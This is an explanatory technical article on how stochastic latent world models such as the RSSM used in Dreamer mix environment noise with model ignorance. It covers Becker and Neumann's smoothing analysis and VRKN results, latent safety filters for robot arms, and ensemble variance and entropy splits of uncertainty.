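# Telling environment noise from model ignorance in stochastic latent world models

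## What is a stochastic latent world model, and what can it be uncertain about?

A world model learns to predict how an environment changes and how an agent's actions affect those changes. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Robots and game-playing agents use such models to predict the results of actions before taking them, which reduces slow, costly or dangerous trial and error. A *latent* world model predicts a compact internal state instead of raw camera images. A *stochastic* one samples part of that state at random, so it can predict different outcomes for the same situation and action.

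A stochastic latent world model's predictions can be uncertain because the environment is random or only partly visible, or because the model had too little training data. The difference matters when a robot's safety system treats uncertain predictions as dangerous.

### Partial observability

A single camera image seldom contains everything that determines what happens next. When a robot arm pulls a block out of a Jenga tower, for example, the image shows where the blocks are but not whether the tower is already swaying or how much weight rests on the block in the gripper. Researchers describe such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which a hidden state changes, partly at random, with each action, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on that state.

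Memory is part of the remedy. Two consecutive images can show a sway that is invisible in a single image, and the resistance of the last few pulls gives some evidence of where the weight lies. A world model for a partly visible environment therefore has to build its internal state from the whole history of observations and actions.

### The recurrent state-space model

The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) does this with a state in two parts, one deterministic and one random. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an agent called PlaNet, and the first three generations of the Dreamer agent also use it as their world model. At each time step $t$ the robot receives an observation $x_t$ (images, joint angles) and chooses an action $a_t$. The core of the model is then

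$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent state:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

where "$\sim$" means "drawn at random from" and the vertical bar means "given". The recurrent state $h_t$ is the memory. A neural network $f$ computes it, without any randomness, from the previous memory, the previous latent and the previous action. The stochastic latent $z_t$ holds what is new at this step. The prior is the model's distribution over that latent before the current observation arrives, and the posterior, which a network called the encoder produces, is the distribution afterwards. The decoder turns memory and latent back into a predicted observation $\hat x_t$. Further small networks predict the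 reward and whether the episode goes on.

The model combines a deterministic part with a random one because each has weaknesses on its own. A purely deterministic model predicts one future for each action, so it cannot represent that a block might or might not slip, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A model with a purely random state has trouble carrying information across many steps. In principle it could learn to set the variance of some components to zero and use those as memory, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may never find this solution. They also made all information from the images pass through the sampled latent, since a direct path would let the network copy its input without learning to predict it.

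PlaNet drew the latent from a Gaussian distribution. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which presented the second Dreamer agent, replaced the Gaussian with a vector of categorical variables, each taking one of a fixed set of values.

Training adjusts all the networks together so as to maximise, over a recorded sequence of $T$ steps,

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]\big]\Big).
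$$

$\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over latents drawn from the posterior. The first term, reconstruction, is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the observation that occurred. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from posterior to prior, the average of $\ln q - \ln p$ over draws from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The whole sum is a lower bound on the log probability of the observed sequence given the actions, which we would like to maximise but cannot compute directly.

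The reconstruction term rewards a latent that holds a lot of detail about the image, while the KL term penalizes every detail that the prior failed to predict. The KL term therefore both trains the prior and limits how much information the posterior takes from the image. Suppose the block slips in one pull out of ten, and nothing in the record shows which pull it will be. The image taken afterwards shows the slip, so the posterior after a slip differs from the posterior after a clean pull. The same prior has to cover both cases, and it is closest to the posteriors on average when it puts about a tenth of its probability on latents that represent a slip.

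*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) tests the third generation of Dreamer on more than 150 tasks. This version splits the KL term into two losses. One, with weight 1, moves the prior towards the posterior, and the other, with weight 0.1, moves the posterior towards the prior. Both switch off when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training can focus on predicting images and rewards. The model also mixes 1 percent of a uniform distribution into every categorical distribution, so that no probability reaches zero or one. These measures stabilise training, but they also affect how well the width of the prior measures uncertainty. Even for a block that moves the same way every time, the prior keeps a little spread, and the two losses do not penalise a small mismatch between prior and posterior.

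### Posterior updates and imagined rollouts

The same network runs in two modes. At every step while the robot operates, the model performs a posterior update: it computes $h_t$, takes in the new image $x_t$ and draws $z_t$ from $q$. If an upright tower was more likely under the prior but the image shows a leaning one, the new latent reflects the lean.

The model receives no new images during an imagined rollout, so it draws $\hat z_t$ from the prior, feeds it into $f$ with a candidate action, draws the next latent, and so on. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment and "rollout" for one the model generates. Dreamer learns its behaviour entirely from rollouts, which start from encoded pieces of past experience.

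In a rollout, each latent state is sampled from a prediction based on the previous sample, and no image corrects early mistakes. The standard objective makes this worse because it trains the prior only on single steps. Hafner and colleagues noted this limitation in 2018 and proposed an extra loss on predictions several steps ahead, though their final agent did not use it. The robot has to judge actions it has not yet taken using the prior, so the prior's uncertainty is the uncertainty that matters for planning and safety.

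### Noise and ignorance

*Aleatoric uncertainty*, or noise, is uncertainty about the next state that more data of the same kind cannot remove, given what the model observes and represents. *Epistemic uncertainty*, or ignorance, comes from limited data or imperfect learning, and more data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin. A dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word, but no similar source could tell them how the coin will land.

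The Jenga tower involves both environment noise and model ignorance. Suppose a block slips at random in one of every ten pulls when the arm pulls it straight out. After thousands of pulls, a good model will learn that rate, but another thousand won't let it predict whether a particular pull will slip. If the arm instead pushes the same block sideways, which it never did in training, the result may be perfectly regular (say the tower always falls), but the model has no data to learn it from. A real robot's training data normally has gaps like this. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, recorded 720 trajectories for an arm that played Jenga: 150 of random motion without contact, 480 successful extractions and 90 failures, which leave out most of the ways a tower can fall.

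What counts as noise depends on the sensors and the encoder. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when a learner has one feature but separate cleanly when it has two. Likewise, a force sensor in the gripper might show which blocks are loose, which would make some of the slipping predictable. If the encoder discards a hairline gap between two blocks because the gap hardly affects reconstruction, the slip stays random for the model even though the camera recorded its cause.

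In the definition of noise, "of the same kind" refers to what each record contains, not to which pushes the robot tried. A recording of a sideways push from the same cameras therefore counts as more data, but somebody has to make it. More data without such recordings may leave the model just as ignorant about sideways pushes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a small construction. All training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit fixes the label. However many examples the first region supplies, the label in the second remains uncertain by a full bit, but a single example from the second region settles it. Young therefore separates ignorance that more samples from the training distribution reduce from ignorance that only data from elsewhere can remove. If the second region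 supplies a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples, the number of examples needed to settle its label grows as $1/\eta$.

In a real tower, weight and friction affect both straight pulls and sideways pushes, so the pulls carry some information about the pushes. Young's construction is therefore an extreme case, but it still describes the robot's situation fairly well. Ten thousand more straight pulls would teach the robot little about the sideways push, while a few careful trials of the push itself might teach it a lot.

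### What a latent safety filter does

A safety filter stands between the robot's motors and whatever controls them, whether a learned policy or a person at a remote control. It lets actions through until one of them threatens to make a failure unavoidable, and then it substitutes an action of its own. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved this computation inside a world model, so that a filter could guard against failures that engineers can recognise in a picture but cannot easily write down as equations, such as spilled sweets or toppled objects. They first train a failure classifier on labelled observations. It gives each model state $s=(h,z)$ a score $\ell(s)$, which is negative if the failure has already happened. From this score they compute a safety value,

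$$
V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},
$$

where $s'$ is the next state that the model predicts for action $a$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its random draws. The value of a state is its present score or the best future value that any action can secure, whichever is lower. A negative value means that failure will follow whatever the robot does. An exact solution is out of reach in a state with hundreds of dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The fallback action is the one that leads to the highest value. At run time the filter predicts one step ahead with the proposed action, lets it pass if the resulting value stays above a small margin, and otherwise executes the fallback.

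In one simulation, an arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recording where the red blocks fell, the classifier flagged only the last observation, at step 28, when they were lying down. The safety value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter lowered the rate of knocking over a red block from 36 to 20 percent and raised the rate of clean successes from 64 to 80 percent.

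All of this happens inside the model, and Nakamura and colleagues state that any assurance extends only to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Gaps in that data can make the filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When they trained a model of a small car on data without right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle. Seo and colleagues show a worse case, in which the training data never showed the car entering one of the forbidden regions. When a rollout took the car there, the model predicted that it jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. The classifier scores this predicted state as safe because it resembles ordinary training data, so the safety value is wrong too.

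Designers therefore add the rule "too uncertain means unsafe". The filter computes an uncertainty score for each predicted transition and treats any transition above a threshold as a failure, whatever the classifier's score. Seo and colleagues built their filter, UNISafe, around this rule.

### Two errors, and the idea of an ensemble

The rule works only as well as the score, and a score that does not separate noise from ignorance can cause two errors. The first is mistaking noise for ignorance. The outcome of the straight pull is uncertain because of the occasional slip, even if a slip does no harm. This uncertainty pushes the score above the threshold, so the filter intervenes and the robot never gets the block out. More data does not fix this, because the slip remains random.

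The opposite error, reading ignorance as noise, lets dangerous actions through. An engineer who wants fewer blocked pulls may raise the threshold until the slips pass. If the untried sideways push scores no higher than the slips, it passes too and topples the tower. When one number covers both kinds of uncertainty, moving the threshold mostly exchanges one error for the other. A safety filter can refuse an action, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of uncertainty can matter when refusing, delaying or gathering information is an option, though it may not matter to someone who is forced to make a prediction.

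An RSSM does not measure its own ignorance separately. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) describes it as a model that succeeds without capturing epistemic uncertainty. Designers usually add an ensemble, a group of predictors that learn from the same recorded transitions but start from different random parameters. Each member has plenty of data on the straight pull, so they should all forecast that the block will come out cleanly nine times in ten and slip otherwise. They agree on the forecast even though the outcome is uncertain. No data constrain their forecasts for the sideways push, so one may predict a standing tower and another a heap of blocks. Designers take this disagreement between members as the sign of ignorance, rather than the spread within each forecast.

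## Why does the spread of the predicted latent mix noise with ignorance?

An RSSM outputs a probability distribution for every latent it predicts, and either randomness or missing data can make that distribution wide. Its width would be the uncertainty score that needs the least compute, since the model already outputs the distribution and no ensemble is required, but it can't separate the two causes. RSSM training also distorts the width by treating some surprises as environment noise when they have another explanation.

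### One forecast, two possible sources

Suppose a model forecasts that a block will slip with probability one half when pulled. The training data may contain ten thousand pulls on such blocks, half of which ended in a slip. Or the data may contain no such pulls, and the network happens to output one half for an unfamiliar input. Either way, the forecast has an entropy of one bit and, if a slip counts as 1 and a clean pull as 0, a variance of 0.25. Any score computed from the forecast alone must be the same in both cases.

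Small samples raise the same problem. A model that fits the observed frequencies will predict a one-in-three chance of a slip whether it has seen one slip in three pulls or a thousand slips in three thousand. The prediction from three thousand pulls is far more reliable, but the probability alone doesn't show this.

The forecast for an unfamiliar action may also be narrow. The RSSM's training objective adds up terms for recorded transitions only. If nobody recorded a sideways push, no term fixes the width of the prior for that push, and the network may extrapolate to a wide distribution or a narrow one. The prior can therefore be wider for a slip that was recorded many times than for a push that was never recorded.

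### Beliefs that later evidence cannot change

Becker and Neumann found a distortion specific to the RSSM, which concerns the evidence the model uses during training to work out which state the environment was in.

A *belief* here is a probability distribution over the state at one time step $t$. Neither the prior nor the posterior uses observations from after that step. A third kind, the *smoothed belief*, uses the whole recording, including everything that happened after step $t$. A robot in operation cannot compute it, but training works on finished recordings, where the future is available. The RSSM ignores this future. Leaving out its deterministic part, as Becker and Neumann do, its inference network has the form

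$$
q_{\text{RSSM}}(z_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T},a_{1:T})=\prod_{t} q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},x_t),
$$

whereas correct inference in the same model would have the form

$$
q_{\text{smooth}}(z_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T},a_{1:T})=\prod_{t} q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{\ge t-1},x_{\ge t}).
$$

One consequence concerns the lower bound that training maximises. The log probability of a recording equals the bound plus a gap, and for the RSSM the gap is

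$$
\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{\ge t-1},x_{\ge t})\,\big]\Big].
$$

Only the distribution on the right depends on later observations, so in general the gap cannot close. The gap remains even for a linear model with Gaussian noise, where a standard algorithm, the Kalman smoother, would close it completely. Becker and Neumann admit that the point may be hypothetical for deep networks, where neither form of inference gives an exact bound, but they take it as a sign that the RSSM's inference has the wrong form.

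The effect on the learned prior matters more for uncertainty. The two bounds contain different KL terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{RSSM:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t-1}\mid x_{\le t-1},\,a_{\le t-1})}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\big]\\
\text{smoothing:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t-1}\mid x_{\le T},\,a_{\le T})}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{\ge t-1},x_{\ge t})\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\big]
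\end{aligned}
$$

The RSSM and smoothing train the same prior $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ but draw the starting state $z_{t-1}$ from different beliefs. The RSSM draws it from a belief formed before $x_t$ arrived. If $x_t$ shows that this belief was wrong, the RSSM still has to learn a transition from the wrong state to the new one. Smoothing would first use $x_t$ to correct the starting state.

Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a stranger who holds a box and says there is a hamster inside. People are usually honest, so the listener believes it. Then the box opens and a cat jumps out. A sensible listener would conclude that the stranger lied. A listener limited to RSSM inference cannot revise the earlier belief that the box held a hamster, so they learn that hamsters can turn into cats. They overestimate the probability of an unlikely event, and therefore the randomness of the world.

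The same thing can happen with the Jenga tower. Suppose a block looks firm, the arm pulls it, and it slips because it was loose all along. Smoothing would change the belief about the block's earlier state, but RSSM inference keeps the belief that the block was firm, so the prior learns that firm blocks sometimes come loose. The two explanations predict about equally many slips for a single pull, but they differ in a long rollout. If looseness is a fixed property of the block, a few gentle tugs without a slip make a later slip unlikely, but if firm blocks come loose at random, every further step adds risk and the predicted uncertainty keeps growing.

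### A test with a known answer

To check whether this happens in practice, Becker and Neumann needed an environment whose noise they knew exactly, so they built one:

$$
z_{t+1}=A z_t+\varepsilon_t,\quad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\,0.01\,I),\qquad x_t=z_t+\delta_t,\quad \delta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\,0.025\,I).
$$

The state has four dimensions, there are no actions, and the matrix $A$ produces a slightly damped oscillation. A typical observation error is about 0.16 per dimension and a typical random disturbance of the state is 0.1, so a single observation leaves real doubt about the state, some of which the next few observations resolve. Becker and Neumann generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps. They fixed the starting distribution and the observation noise at their true values, so the model learned only the 16 entries of $A$ and a single transition variance.

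They trained with both bounds and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. With the smoothing bound, the model recovered the true transition variance of 0.01. With the RSSM bound, it learned a much larger variance. The smoothing bound also gave a transition matrix about ten times closer to the true one. The RSSM's estimates of the hidden states were worse than the posterior that a Kalman filter computes from the true model, even though neither uses future observations.

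The RSSM's inference has no exact solution, so it needed a neural network, and that network might have caused the errors. To test this, Becker and Neumann ran the smoothing bound with both the exact Kalman smoother and a neural network that reads the observations backwards. Both versions did equally well, which leaves the objective as the cause.

The excess comes from the training objective, not from a shortage of data. The model had 50,000 observations from which to learn 17 numbers, and using the smoothing bound on the same data gave the right variance. The excess is therefore neither noise in the environment, whose variance is only 0.01, nor ignorance that more data would reduce.

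Becker and Neumann measured the inflation only in this small model, so its size in a full Dreamer agent remains uncertain. Seo and colleagues offer some evidence from larger models. While building their safety filter, they found that the distribution an RSSM predicts does not match the real noise in the dynamics. They attribute this to training, which shapes the stochastic latent to give useful samples for predicting the next state but does not require its variance to be a calibrated measure of noise. (A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time.) The mismatch does not confirm that the width is always too large, but it is a second reason not to treat the prior's width as a measure of the environment's noise. Better calibration would not solve the whole problem, since the prior's width for an unrecorded push would still be arbitrary.

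### Does inflated noise do the work of ignorance?

If RSSMs learn the wrong noise level, Becker and Neumann suggest that the error helps the agents built on them, which may explain why those agents perform so well. A world model is trained to assign high probability to recorded observations, but the agent is judged by how much reward it earns, a discrepancy known as objective mismatch. As the agent explores, it also reaches states that the model wasn't trained on. If the model assigns high probability to wrong predictions there, it can steer the agent away from useful parts of the environment. Other model-based agents deal with this by estimating the model's ignorance explicitly. The RSSM's inflated noise may have a similar effect unintentionally, because a prior that keeps some probability on unlikely outcomes is less prone to overconfidence.

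If this hypothesis is right, correct inference should make agents perform worse, because it removes the inflated noise. Adding an explicit estimate of ignorance should then restore their performance.

For the first test, Becker and Neumann changed the RSSM as little as possible. Their Smoothing RSSM adds a recurrent network that processes the encoded images from last to first, so that inference at each step can use later images. To represent ignorance, they used Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training, here 10 percent. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, so each pass uses a slightly different network, and the variation between passes gives a rough estimate of uncertainty about the network's weights.

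They ran these models inside PlaNet on six simulated control tasks and inside Dreamer on eight, usually with 10 seeds per task. Returns on these tasks go up to 1,000. Smoothing lowered the average final return in all fourteen cases, as the first prediction held. When the agent had to swing a ball into a cup, PlaNet's return fell from 783 to 233. The drops were often smaller with Dreamer, for example from 828 to 750 for a running cheetah. Contrary to the second prediction, dropout did not restore the Smoothing RSSM's performance when averaged over the tasks. It also made no difference to the original RSSM.

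Becker and Neumann blame the extra backward network, which they consider poorly designed for the purpose. A more specific reason to distrust the comparison is that the backward network summarises all later images in training but receives only the current one in operation. The Smoothing RSSM therefore acts on inputs that differ from those it learned on, and this alone could lower its returns, regardless of what happened to the noise.

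### The Variational Recurrent Kalman Network

A fairer test needs a model that can smooth during training without an additional network. Becker and Neumann built one, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). Its latent state follows a linear equation with Gaussian noise,

$$
z_{t+1}\sim\mathcal N\big(A_t z_t+b_t,\ \sigma_t^{\text{dyn}}\big),
$$

and a neural network computes $A_t$, $b_t$ and the noise $\sigma_t^{\text{dyn}}$ anew at each step from the current state estimate and the action. The equation is linear for one step, but the behaviour over many steps can be as curved as the environment requires. $A_t$ is diagonal with entries between 0.1 and 0.99, which keeps the state from growing without limit. There is no deterministic memory.

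The encoder turns each image into a latent observation $w_t$ and a variance $r_t$, which expresses how little the image reveals. Since all covariances are diagonal, the update can be written for one dimension at a time. If the prior has mean $m_t^-$ and variance $v_t^-$, the posterior mean is

$$
m_t^+=m_t^-+k_t\,(w_t-m_t^-),\qquad k_t=\frac{v_t^-}{v_t^-+r_t}.
$$

When something blocks the camera, $r_t$ is large, $k_t$ is close to zero, and the model keeps its prediction. When the view is clear, $k_t$ is close to one and the image decides. After the last step of a recording, a backward pass corrects the earlier estimates:

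$$
m_{t-1}^{s}=m_{t-1}^{+}+c_{t-1}\,(m_t^{s}-m_t^{-}),\qquad c_{t-1}=\frac{A_{t-1}\,v_{t-1}^{+}}{v_t^{-}}.
$$

The superscript $s$ marks smoothed values. The bracket is the difference between the smoothed estimate at step $t$ and the model's prediction for that step, and the equation passes a share of it back to step $t-1$. In the hamster example, this step lets the listener conclude that the box held a cat from the beginning. The backward pass has no parameters to learn, and in operation the robot leaves it out and uses the posterior. Dropout layers in the dynamics network represent the model's ignorance, so the VRKN has a separate component for each kind of uncertainty.

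On the standard tasks, the VRKN behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Without dropout it fell behind the RSSM, and dropout raised its average return on all eight Dreamer tasks. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, dropout raised the return from 442 to 819, compared with 837 for the RSSM. Overall, the full VRKN roughly matched the RSSM and tended to need less experience to reach a given return. It did so without a deterministic memory, whereas a purely stochastic RSSM performed poorly even after Becker and Neumann enlarged its state from 30 to 230 dimensions. They suspect that the inflated noise makes such a model unstable, and that this is why the RSSM needs its deterministic part.

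The hypothesis fits most of these results, but they do not prove it. Dropout generally reduces overfitting, so it may have helped the VRKN without providing a useful estimate of the model's ignorance. Becker and Neumann also switched it off when they evaluated the agents, so its benefit came through training and data collection, not through indicating uncertainty when the agents chose actions during evaluation. They judged the full agents by reward alone, so nobody knows whether the returns fell because the noise estimates shrank.

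Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not help a safety filter much. Inflated noise may protect a model from overconfidence in general, but a filter has to identify which actions are unfamiliar. The inflation depends on how often later observations overturn earlier beliefs, which depends more on sensor quality than on the amount of data. A well-practised pull on a half-hidden block could get a wider prior than an untried push on a fully visible one.

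### Tasks where the noise matters

The standard tasks are almost deterministic, so a wrong noise estimate costs little there. Becker and Neumann changed four of them to make it matter. They disturbed the agent's actions with random noise and restricted what the agent could see in three ways:

- **Occlusion.** Discs drifted across the image, or walls slid over it from right to left. The walls tended to hide the same parts of the scene for several steps in a row, so the agent had to remember and predict over longer periods.
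- **Missing images.** The agent received only every $n$-th image, with $n$ drawn at random between 4 and 8.
- **Sensor fusion.** Images were missing in the same way, but the agent received part of its own position at every step. In the ball-and-cup task, for instance, it always knew where the cup was and had to find the ball in the occasional image.

The table gives the average final return of Dreamer agents, with the VRKN's figure before the RSSM's.

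| Condition | Cheetah run | Walker walk | Cart and pole | Ball and cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc occlusion | 579 / 532 | 540 / 565 | 504 / 430 | 607 / 513 |
| Wall occlusion | 678 / 639 | 704 / 602 | 765 / 711 | 862 / 790 |
| Missing images, no action noise | 480 / 385 | 296 / 139 | 590 / 429 | 806 / 634 |
| Missing images, action noise | 431 / 302 | 331 / 117 | 595 / 558 | 633 / 203 |
| Sensor fusion, no action noise | 629 / 578 | 747 / 733 | 691 / 441 | 886 / 797 |
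| Sensor fusion, action noise | 595 / 481 | 663 / 635 | 547 / 354 | 810 / 478 |

The VRKN has the higher average in 23 of the 24 comparisons, though some differences, such as those for the walker with sensor fusion, are well within the statistical error. The relative gaps are largest when images are missing, as the theory suggests. Between images, small errors accumulate and the belief drifts from the true state. When the discrepancy appears with the next image, the RSSM has to attribute all of it to the last transition, so the noise estimate for that transition grows. The VRKN uses smoothing, which spreads the discrepancy over all steps since the previous image.

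The occlusion results need some caution because only the visible pixels counted towards the reconstruction loss during training. This requires a mask of the occluded areas, which Becker and Neumann acknowledge a real robot would not have. They also found that the VRKN's reconstructions of hidden scenes looked much better than the RSSM's, but the gain in reward was small.

The table is only indirect evidence about noise estimates. The VRKN differs from the RSSM in its update rule, memory and use of dropout as well as in smoothing, and any of these could account for part of its advantage. The VRKN can also skip its update when an image is missing, but this does not explain the advantage, because a version that instead received a flag with each image, as the RSSM did, performed about equally well overall.

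### Samples from a single model as an uncertainty score

Some recent work deliberately uses the spread of one model's predictions as its uncertainty signal. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) addresses robots that must find something they cannot yet see, such as a fridge outside the camera's view. Its model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, not an RSSM, so it predicts the encoded form of future images and never reconstructs the images themselves. Such models usually predict a single future. If the fridge stood on the right in most training kitchens, a model of this usual kind will predict it on the right in a new kitchen too.

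Feng and colleagues replace this single prediction with a random one. They use flow matching, a technique in which a network learns to transform random Gaussian noise, step by step, into samples from a target distribution, here the possible future latents. Each draw of the initial noise, or seed, leads to a different future. The model draws $N$ seeds for a candidate sequence of actions and computes the variance of the resulting latents, averaged over their $d$ dimensions:

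$$
U=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_{i=1..N}\big(\hat z_{j}^{(i)}\big).
$$

The planner then searches for actions that minimize the average squared distance to the goal, minus $\beta U$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much exploration counts. This planner favors actions with a high $U$, whereas a safety filter would avoid them.

Feng and colleagues call the samples an "ensemble" and their variance "disagreement". These terms are misleading here because all the samples come from one network with one set of weights. Their variance is the spread within a single forecast, so two separately trained models could both have a large $U$ while making identical forecasts.

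The justification has two steps. If the predictor is well trained, $U$ is an unbiased estimate of $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, the average variance of the true future latent given the history and the actions, where $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which leads to the bound

$$
H(z'\mid \text{history, actions})\le \frac d2\ln\!\Big(2\pi e\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}\Big).
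$$

The two sides are equal only for a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Otherwise the variance may be large while the entropy is small. For example, if the fridge is either far to the left or far to the right, the predicted latents lie far apart, but the uncertainty about which side it is on is only about one bit. Feng and colleagues accept this and treat $U$ as a practical bonus rather than an estimate of entropy.

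The next step connects $U$ to expected information gain, which is how much an agent can expect to learn from an observation. Usually, the agent learns about the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues replace the parameters with the random seed, so the gain is the entropy of the future latent minus its entropy once the seed is known. Because the seed determines the future, they drop the second entropy and keep the first, which the bound limits. (For a continuous latent, the second entropy is minus infinity, so the equation is best read as an analogy.) The substitution matters because a robot cannot learn about a seed for later use. If the future depends on a coin toss, the seed decides between heads and tails, and by this measure even the thousandth toss is informative.

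The score is still reasonable for Feng and colleagues' intended task. A fridge has a fixed place, but training on more kitchens would not reveal where it is in this one, so under the definitions used here the uncertainty counts as noise before the robot looks around. The robot can remove this uncertainty by turning its head, and a planner that seeks variance will make it do so. This argument holds if the training data cover situations like the present one and most of the variance comes from fixed facts that looking will reveal. A television showing static breaks the second condition because the predictions stay varied however long the robot watches.

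The experiments fit this reading, though the samples are small. In a simulated kitchen, Feng and colleagues ran 60 episodes per method. The ordinary deterministic model reached the goal in 45 percent of them, the stochastic model without the exploration bonus in 72 percent, and the stochastic model with the bonus in 80 percent. Most of the improvement came from predicting several futures rather than from seeking variance. They also sorted 39 episodes by how much of the goal the robot could see at the start. When less than half was visible, the bonus raised successes from 1 to 5 out of 6. When at least 95 percent was visible, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. In a maze task, removing the bonus lowered performance by 6 or 7 percentage points, based on a single run for each setting.

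None of these tests checks whether $U$ can recognise a situation the model has not learned. The proof assumes a well-trained predictor, so it does not cover that case. In a room unlike any in the training data, the sampled futures may all contain the same fridge that is not there, and $U$ will then be close to zero.

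## How do ensembles split uncertainty into noise and ignorance?

With an ensemble, a designer can measure separately how wide the members' forecasts are on average and how much they differ. The two standard methods, one based on variance and one on entropy, average the members' forecasts and divide the total uncertainty of that average into a noise term and an ignorance term.

### The variance split

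Suppose each of $K$ members predicts how far the tower will lean after a push, and member $k$'s forecast has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The average of these forecasts is a mixture. Drawing from it amounts to picking a member at random and then drawing the lean $y$ from that member's forecast. The mixture's mean $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_k$. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, and under member $k$ the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2$. It follows that

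$$
\operatorname{Var}(y)=\frac1K\sum_k\big(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2\big)-\bar\mu^2
=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{ignorance}}.
$$

The law of total variance splits an ensemble's predictive variance into a noise term and an ignorance term. The noise term is the mean of the members' variances, which is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. The ignorance term is the variance of the members' means. The score that Feng and colleagues compute from one network's samples belongs entirely to the noise term.

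*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to an agent that predicts its future reward. The noise estimate is the average of the members' predicted spreads, and the ignorance estimate is the variance of their predicted means.

### The entropy split

The second method replaces variance with entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let $p_k$ be member $k$'s forecast and $\bar p$ the average forecast. The total uncertainty is $H(\bar p)$, and the noise term is the average of the members' own entropies. Subtracting one from the other leaves

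$$
H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)=\frac1K\sum_k\sum_y p_k(y)\log_2\frac{p_k(y)}{\bar p(y)}=\frac1K\sum_k\mathrm{KL}\big[p_k\,\|\,\bar p\big].
$$

The right-hand side is the average divergence of the members from their common forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members make the same forecast. It is also the *mutual information* between the outcome and the model, the average number of bits that seeing the outcome would reveal about which member is right.

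*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this split to Depeweg and colleagues. It explains that assuming one hypothesis is correct removes all ignorance, so the entropy of that hypothesis's prediction is entirely noise. Since the correct hypothesis is unknown, the method averages this entropy over all hypotheses to get the noise term.

The table shows both splits for two members that forecast whether a block will slip. For the variances, a slip counts as 1 and a clean pull as 0.

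| Members' forecasts of a slip | Total entropy | Entropy: noise | Entropy: ignorance | Variance: noise | Variance: ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average forecast, but under the split, the uncertainty in the first counts as noise and nearly all of the uncertainty in the second counts as ignorance. The last row is the well-practised pull, where a slip happens one time in ten and both ensemble members have learned that rate.

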